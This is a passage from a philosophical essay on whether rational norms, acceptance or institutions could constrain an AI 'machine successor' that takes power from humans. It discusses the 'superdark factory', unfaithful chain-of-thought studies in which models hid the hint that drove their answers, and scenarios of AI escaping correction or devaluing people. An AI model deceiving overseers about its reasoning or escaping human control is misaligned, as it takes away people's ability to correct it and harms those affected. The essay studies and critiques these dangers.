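The rationalists' best argument against both critics is about what we mean when we call something intelligent. A river takes an efficient route to the sea, but we don't call it intelligent, because nothing it does could be a mistake. When we call an octopus intelligent, we have some idea of what a mistake would be for it, such as trying to open a jar by pushing the lid. We would therefore have no grounds for calling anything intelligent, even something alien, if ideas of correctness and error didn't apply to it.

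This is a good argument, but it proves less than Negarestani needs. We can judge that the octopus has made a mistake even though it can't discuss it with us. Roden's descendants with their shared workspace would pass the same test. If their bridge fell down, they would have got something wrong, whether or not any of them could say so. So the argument shows that we need norms to recognise an intelligence, but not that the intelligence has to give reasons. A rationalist who wants that second conclusion has to go back to Davidson, or to Kanzi and his teachers.

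The argument is also about recognition, and things can exist without anyone recognising them. Bats navigated by echo for millions of years before anyone detected their cries around 1940. A rationalist could reply that the bats were always recognisable and people only lacked the right microphones, but Roden is thinking of agents that we couldn't recognise with any instrument.

Roden presents the problem as a quarrel between Scylla and Charybdis, the two sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla says there can be agents we could never recognise, so the concept of an agent extends further than our ability to apply it. Charybdis finds this absurd, because anything that is an agent must be recognisable as one. Roden thinks siding with Charybdis gains the rationalists very little. They could then say only that agents are whatever our present practices lead us to call agents, which is no guide to a future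 in which those practices may have disappeared.

Siding with Scylla creates a problem for Roden as well. If nothing could ever count as evidence that a hyperplastic being was an agent, it is unclear why it would be an agent and a volcano would not. Roden needs this distinction because he excluded abandoned phones from the posthuman on the grounds that they aren't agents. He admits in 2018 that his position, taken to its limit, gives him no principled way to tell when a disconnection has happened. He can still say that there may be things our concepts don't fit, but he can no longer justify calling them agents.

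One claim in Negarestani's 2025 essay avoids this problem because it concerns authority rather than existence. He demands that "whatever claims authority over us" remain open to challenge and correction. He denies that this would bind the future to our norms, since he asks only that power stay intelligible enough for people to correct it. On this view, strange intelligences may exist, but nobody has to accept their verdicts merely because they are more capable. This is a strong reply to Le, who ends by leaving the decision to time.

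This is a weak reply to Roden, who claimed that posthumans' lives might matter in ways we can't yet judge, not that posthumans would have authority over us. Negarestani would count anything that can make judgements as human and protect it accordingly, which offers nothing to a being that matters but can't make judgements. Roden says little about how people should deal with a feral machine that is taking their land and matters in no way they can detect.

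## Whether rational norms could constrain a machine successor, 2019 to 2026

People losing their farms to a feral machine would probably care less about whether it counted as an agent than about whether anything could hold it back. The neorationalists think that rational norms apply even to a machine successor, meaning an artificial agent, or a population of them, that takes over the power to direct events from humans. Whether those norms would constrain it depends on what "constrain" means.

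Three kinds of constraint could apply to a village cricket club treasurer who wants to spend the club's £9,000 on a holiday. The first is a constraint by definition: a treasurer looks after money for the members, so if she spends it on herself she has stopped acting as their treasurer, even if she keeps the title. This does nothing to protect the money. The second is a constraint by acceptance, in which she adopts the club's rules as her own and leaves the money alone because it isn't hers. It works only as long as she goes on accepting the rules. The third is a constraint by institutions. The club may require a second signature on every payment, have an accountant check the books each spring, or let the members vote her out. These measures can work on a dishonest treasurer too, if the second signatory is independent of her.

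Negarestani's 2025 essay against Land relies on three kinds of constraint without separating them, although they fail in different circumstances. The first is a matter of definition, since he writes that an intelligence nobody can make intelligible isn't one. The second depends on the agent's acceptance of norms. He describes an agent that "can bind itself by norms", by which he means accepting them along with what his 2014 essay called the "ramifications and growing obligations" of doing so. The third depends on institutions, which would have to do the correcting if power is to "remain intelligible enough to be corrected", as he asks.

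### Who counts as a person

Wolfendale has worked out most fully what sort of agent could accept norms. Wolfendale, in *The Revenge of Reason*, a book with prefaces by both Brassier and Negarestani, opposes anyone who would, in the publisher's words, "chain the fate of humanity to its animal nature". For him, what matters about persons is autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals. Newson's review, *Artificial reason*, lays out his reasoning roughly like this:

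1. Many systems solve problems, but only an autonomous one can choose which problems to solve.
2. To choose, it has to represent how the world ought to be as well as how it is, so autonomy requires norms.
3. Norms require reasons, because an agent takes responsibility for a norm by working out what it commits her to.
4. Reasons require language, which is why, as Brandom says, the giving and asking for them never ends.
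5. So an autonomous agent has no goal that it couldn't in principle revise.

Wolfendale follows Kant and Brandom in thinking that a self comes into being through thoughts about what "I should" do. A satnav finds the quickest route to the office, but the driver can decide on the way that she ought to visit her mother instead, and then wonder whether she has been neglecting her for years. Wolfendale also thinks that beings made of any material can give and ask for reasons, so an artificial general intelligence could be a person on the same terms as the driver and, as Newson puts it, "many times more powerful".

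Newson argues that if language makes reasoning possible, a fluent language model ought to be more autonomous than a dog or a newborn baby. Wolfendale, who classes language models with parrots, denies this. Newson replies that he must then point to some other feature of reasoners, perhaps a cognitive architecture that brains have and language models lack. If we can't detect this feature by listening to someone talk, he has less reason to be sure that no animal has it, though he has been sure enough to argue against vegetarianism. The same problem would arise with a machine successor. People would have a lot to gain from knowing whether it was a person, but talking to it wouldn't settle the question.

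For Negarestani, making the title of human transferable "cuts both ways". Anyone who accepts that a machine has acquired the title owes the machine recognition, must not dominate it, and must refuse to bring back slavery in a new form. If the machine can't make judgements, calling it superintelligent is "coronation without jurisdiction". This definition of the human can't stop a machine, but people can use it to decide whether they may switch the machine off and whether its verdicts deserve any respect. They could make a serious mistake by denying recognition to a machine that has acquired the title, or by deferring to one that can't make judgements.

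### Building in the right to object

Negarestani doesn't want to rely on anyone's good character, human or artificial. His 2025 proposal, "instituted revisability", takes the conditions he set in his reply to Le (a chance to challenge, a duty to answer and a record) and extends them to anyone who holds power.

Suppose a benefits office's program stops a man's disability payments because he missed an appointment. Under Negarestani's conditions, he can find out the reason for the decision and respond with what philosophers call a defeater, a fact that undermines the reason, such as a hospital record showing that he was in surgery that morning. The office has to accept the record or explain what is wrong with it. If it accepts the record, it pays him what he lost and notes the mistake, so that the next patient doesn't have to fight the same case. If the staff restored his payments just to get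 rid of him, he would be happy, but the office would have no record of the mistake to help the next patient.

Negarestani's position doesn't require anyone to explain a system fully before it starts running, or to put every decision to a vote. He grants Land that majorities can be stupid, that special interests can capture institutions, and that participation can become an empty ceremony. He also grants that some processes are beyond anyone's control. He writes that "thinking is not a steering wheel" and compares it instead to designing the steering gear, so that people can still correct a course none of them chose.

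The office gives the man a hearing because a tribunal can require one, backed by judges and, if necessary, the police. Negarestani says little about what would make a machine grant a hearing. A successor has by definition taken over the power to direct events, so if people can still force it to answer an appeal, it hasn't succeeded them yet.

This leaves two ways for his institutions to work. People could set them up during the handover, while they still control things the machines need, such as electricity and chip factories. Or, if there are many successors and none is strong enough to ignore the others, they might maintain such institutions among themselves, as medieval merchants ran their own courts. Those institutions might be of little use to human beings, though, just as the merchants' courts were of little use to peasants.

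### A capable system that answers to no reasons

Imagine a program that shares out the water in a dry river basin far better than the officials did. Its owners let it adjust its own methods, and after ten years nobody could run the basin by hand. One summer it leaves a village's fields dry. A long investigation might trace the causes, but the program has no view about whether the village should have had the water.

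By Negarestani's definition the program isn't a rational agent, so the villagers owe it no deference and wouldn't wrong it by switching it off. But their fields are still dry, and switching it off would dry out everyone else's. The program can't accept norms, so only institutions are left to constrain it. The obvious step is to make somebody answerable for the program, as the engineer was answerable for the lamp on her bridge. But the engineer knew what the lamp responded to. An official who spends ten years beside a program that is nearly always right will keep her authority to overrule it, but will gradually lose the ability to tell when she should use it.

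Negarestani describes the same danger in *A Darkness unto Itself* (TripleAmpersand Journal, 2026), writing that "formal discretion can survive after substantive agency has been hollowed out". Airlines deal with a milder version of this danger by making pilots practise flying by hand. The officials could likewise run the basin themselves for a few weeks every year. They would waste some water and farmers would complain, but somebody would still know how to run the basin.

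In the essay, published on 16 October 2026, Negarestani changes his mind about how typical such a program is. He still holds that *Intelligence and Spirit* gives the right criterion for rational agency, the ability to justify and revise commitments, but he no longer regards Kanzi's education as a likely guide to how AI will develop. Present systems, he says, show another path, along which "operational agency can intensify without the rational integration" that he associates with sapience. He means that they get better at doing things, and even at reconfiguring themselves, without their commitments being connected so that giving one up would oblige them to reconsider the others.

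This concession weakens his 2018 argument that a machine able to plot against us would already belong to the community of reasoners. If power to act can grow without rational integration, a machine could be dangerous long before it could argue with anyone, and cases like the water program would be more typical than cases like Kanzi.

One test of his empirical claim about present systems is whether the reasons a model writes out govern what it does. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. In the other cases, the written justification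 left out the hint that had apparently decided the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more encouraging result the same year. When a task was too hard for a model to do without writing out its steps, the model had difficulty hiding what it was doing from someone who read them. Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the percentages may be out of date.

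The results fit Negarestani's claim but do not establish it, because people do the same thing. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair and said they chose it for its quality. None mentioned its position. Yet shoppers are rational agents, because if somebody proves to them that the pairs are identical, they have to stop saying that one is better made, and most will.

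A better test of rational integration would therefore be to show a model that its stated reason is bad, then check whether it behaves differently the next day and in other tasks where it would have relied on that reason. If it apologised and then carried on as before, its reasons would have little effect on its behaviour.

### The firm without people

Negarestani wrote his 2026 essay in reply to a design for a company with nobody in it. In *The Superdark Factory*, Jay (2026) announces a paper of the same name, written with Marek Poliks, Roberto Alonso Trillo, Ty Dunn and Hugh Scott-Douglas. A robot factory is "dark" when nobody inside needs the light. Ministry of Testing's *The Dark Software Factory* describes the software equivalent, in which an engineer writes in plain English what a piece of software should do, and AI writes, tests, repairs and ships it. In a superdark factory, nobody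 writes the description either. The factory decides what to make and why, and its designers hope it will come up with things they couldn't have specified.

Jay traces the idea to late-night conversations in the 2010s about autonomous corporations run on blockchains, and thinks it was mostly speculation then but is now close to becoming an engineering problem. Jay also describes the project as working out how to build a "torment nexus" to understand it better. The phrase comes from an internet joke about a company that proudly builds the thing a novelist had warned against.

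The architect of such a factory acts mainly at the start, through what the authors call the Stackelberg move. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed markets in which one firm commits itself first and its rival has to adapt. Here the architect commits first by setting the conditions within which the factory organises itself. Afterwards the two deal with each other through a negotiable charter, which the factory can partly revise. The authors reject closer control because a governor who has to approve every plan will only get products that she and her colleagues already "know how to want".

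Suppose a factory of this kind starts by making software for hearing aids, and after eighteen months it switches to betting apps.

If the factory always moves to whatever earns most, it has kept the same goal and changed only the means, although on a quick reading of Wolfendale's argument it is autonomous because it has chosen a new problem to solve. To meet Negarestani's definition, it would need to treat "betting apps earn more" as an answer that somebody could reject, perhaps because most of the profit comes from addicts, and be able to change what it makes in response.

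Whether the factory can accept a norm depends on whether it can know anything about itself. According to Negarestani's reply in TripleAmpersand Journal, the authors hold that a description of the factory's insides is of little practical use to an outsider. They conclude that no part of the factory should be able to form a working model of the whole, and then that its identity has to come from outside. Negarestani thinks the argument goes further than its premises allow. Nobody who works in a large hospital understands all of it, but the pharmacists can still find out that two similar labels are causing mistakes, and change them. He says a rational agent doesn't need complete knowledge of itself, only enough to "reopen the terms" on which it has been acting.

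He seems right about this. The paper's version would also make promises impossible. If the factory's sales agents agreed to leave addicts alone, nothing would connect their agreement to what the other agents were building. Human companies solve this with directors, who usually know only a fraction of the business but whose signatures bind all of it. To accept norms, a factory would need something that did the directors' job.

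The charter is the institutional constraint. A critic might say that it merely restores human mastery in a cleverer way, because the architect gives up command only after deciding what the factory will be. The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis thought that capitalists and Marxists shared this dream of mastering nature and production. Negarestani rejects the criticism because the architect really does give up control over how the factory organises itself and can't foresee the result. An asymmetry remains, however, because the architect helped to establish what the factory is.

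He adds that the asymmetry can't be permanent. The authors, borrowing from Guattari, say the factory's identity lies in its relations, not in a fixed list of parts. If so, the relations it later forms with banks, suppliers and gamblers help make it what it is, and its founding boundary has no special status. The objection is to the architect's authority, but it applies equally to any safeguard the architect puts in at the start. Under the authors' own theory, a clause limiting the factory to medical software would be one relation among many.

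Another weakness is that the charter has only two parties and leaves out the gamblers' families, though the factory has considerable power over their lives. In 2025 Negarestani wrote that a system we can only admire, fear or obey "is a sovereign". In 2026 he praised the audacity of making opacity a condition of governance. He can hold both views if the opacity concerns only what the factory will do next. Its architects needn't be able to predict the betting apps, but once the apps exist, an outsider has to be able to find out why they exist and object.

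Past that point, appealing to darkness becomes a way of avoiding questions. In his 2019 review, Moynihan compared people who thought superintelligence would cancel human standards in advance to Mr Mystic, a character in Thomas Love Peacock's novel *Melincourt* (1817) who expects darkness to free him from public criteria.

### A successor that reasons its way out of caring

A different successor might be an excellent reasoner and still conclude that human beings don't matter much. It would fully satisfy the definition, and it would not have violated the norms it had accepted, since it would have reached that conclusion by following them.

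Wolfendale argues that no autonomous agent could properly reach this conclusion, because one demand binds all such agents, whatever they want. In a passage that Newson quotes, he says that the only thing that matters necessarily "is that something must matter", and that therefore "we should care about the freedom of ourselves and others". The first missing step seems to be that things matter only to agents who can set goals, so an agent for whom anything matters has to value the freedom to set them. The second seems to be that this freedom is the same in every agent, so it would be arbitrary to value only one's own.

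The last step is the doubtful one. A singer has to look after her own voice to sing, but she isn't being arbitrary if she takes no interest in strangers' voices. The successor could agree that something must matter and still hold that many things would matter if it were the only free agent left.

Even if the argument works, it may not protect us. Wolfendale speaks of promoting freedom and remarks that his position is surprisingly similar to utilitarianism, which has long faced the objection that it would sacrifice a few people for a larger total of happiness. A successor that set out to increase the total amount of freedom could calculate that a power station built on the fields that feed a city would run far more minds, each freer than any human being. Negarestani's rule against domination does better, because it forbids the successor to take the fields without giving the farmers a say,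 however much total freedom would increase.

Wolfendale is a socialist partly because he thinks people understand and change themselves together. Newson also objects that a right-wing accelerationist could describe our dependence on one another as one more natural obstacle for technology to remove. The objection is stronger if a machine successor makes it about its dependence on us, because the machine might actually be able to remove that dependence.

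She also thinks that our sense of justice depends on what kind of creatures we are. People support access to hormone treatment because it relieves distress and advances equality. They object when an AI system produces pornographic images of real people because of what this does to the people depicted. Both judgements rely on facts about human bodies and social life. A successor could learn these facts, as a vet learns what hurts a horse. But most vets also care when a horse is in pain, and the definition of a reasoner doesn't guarantee that a successor would.

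A successor could accept all the obligations on Negarestani's list, keep up the institutions, and still take things from us that we wanted to keep. States sometimes take a family's house to build a railway. In a well-run country the family can read the plans, question the engineers at a public inquiry and appeal to a court. Sometimes the family wins and the railway goes somewhere else, but often the family loses and the house is demolished. A successor that treated us the way a good planning system treats homeowners would be answerable to reasons in every sense the rationalists have described.

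### When stopping to explain is a handicap

Negarestani insists, against Land, that winning isn't the same as being right. But agents that stop to justify themselves still have to survive among agents that don't, so a careful machine successor may not outlast its rivals.

Vallier (2025) offers a theory of such populations. John von Neumann founded both game theory and the theory of machines that copy themselves, but nobody combined the two. In game theory, players choose strategies but don't multiply, and the theory of self-copying machines leaves out strategic choice. Vallier argues that today's AI systems both choose strategies and multiply, because they pursue objectives and their numbers rise and fall with their performance. He calls such systems strategic replicators.

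Suppose half the agents in a market check their reasons before they act and the other half don't. The careful agents lose a little business by checking, so their number grows by 8 per cent a month while the number of careless agents grows by 10. The careful agents make up about a quarter of the population after five years and about a tenth after ten, though none of them has changed its mind or lost an argument. The definition only lets us say that rational agents are becoming rare. Their share shrinks because they accept the norms, since the agents that accept them are the ones that lose business by following them.

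Negarestani, following Bogdanov, answers that people can change what gets selected. He also points out that selection works on units of different sizes at once. A bank that pays bonuses for short-term profits promotes reckless traders and loses cautious ones until it collapses, so selection among banks works against the recklessness that selection among traders favours. Likewise, a firm full of careless agents might lose to one whose agents check one another. This protection is limited, because software can copy itself in minutes while a badly run firm may take years to fail. In the meantime its agents can move to other firms, as reckless traders sometimes do.

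Legislators could speed things up by making careless firms pay for the damage, but they would have to find the firms, and *Algorithmic Entities* (2021) gives reasons to doubt that they can. Algorithms can already lawfully have sole control of American limited liability companies, and of most kinds of legal entity in most countries. Governments, particularly in the United States, can't determine who controls the companies they register, so an algorithm can do business and accumulate wealth without anybody knowing that it is an algorithm. Companies can also move to another country's rules quickly and cheaply, and jurisdictions compete for registrations, so any one jurisdiction that insisted on human control would mostly drive companies away.

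Many ship owners register their ships in Panama or Liberia, partly because the rules are convenient. Other countries responded by inspecting ships that dock in their ports, and since 1982 a group of European states has shared the work and the results. A dangerous ship can be detained in Rotterdam whatever flag it flies. Companies run by machines could be regulated in a similar way, because they need data centres, electricity and bank accounts, all of which are in some country. A country could refuse power to any data centre whose operators won't name a person responsible for it. This would work about as well as port inspection, which works fairly well as long as most of the important ports take part.

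### Reasoners that feel nothing

Rational norms might protect some machines too much, as well as protecting people too little. Negarestani bases entitlement on sapience, not sentience, so it covers any reasoner, even one with no experiences, if such a thing is possible.

Suppose that during a power cut at a veterinary college, the generator can run either the ventilator of a dog in surgery or the computer on which an artificial reasoner is working. If the computer stops, the reasoner is gone for good. Everyone agrees that the reasoner feels nothing. Negarestani's rules forbid treating it as a tool, and they don't mention the dog. Most people would save the dog, and the reasoner's objections, however good, would probably not change their minds.

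The idea of wronging something that can't feel isn't absurd in itself. If a novelist's executor promises him she will publish his last book, then burns it after his funeral, he will never suffer from it, but many people would say she wronged him. A rationalist can explain this by saying she broke a commitment to him. But the novelist once cared about the book in a way he could feel, and people may be responding to that.

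Newson would question whether the two abilities can be separated so neatly. Wolfendale is enthusiastic about predictive processing, the theory that thinking consists of making predictions and correcting their errors. Many scientists who work on this theory believe that every living thing does something similar, so that even a slime mould moving towards sugar has a minimal sense that the sugar is good. Newson asks why philosophers who are open-minded about silicon should be parochial about their "carbon cohabitants". She proposes a continuum of reasoners, and the dog would have some claim to a place on it. This doesn't settle whether the slime mould or the machine feels anything, but it makes a sharp line between sapient beings and the rest look less natural.

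Reasoners without feelings would also strain institutions such as courts. Courts rely on fines and prison partly because people dislike these punishments. A reasoner that feels nothing would take a punishment into account only if it interfered with a goal. The owner of such a reasoner could also start a million copies overnight, each entitled to a hearing, so that someone whose disability payment had stopped would never get one.

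Negarestani speaks of contestability "under scarcity", so he knows that hearings are limited, and he could give a partial answer. An objection is no stronger when a million copies repeat it, so a tribunal could hear it once and reply to all of them. But every copy that runs uses more water and electricity. In the dry river basin, somebody would have to decide whether water should go first to cooling the computers of a million reasoners that feel nothing or to one village for drinking.
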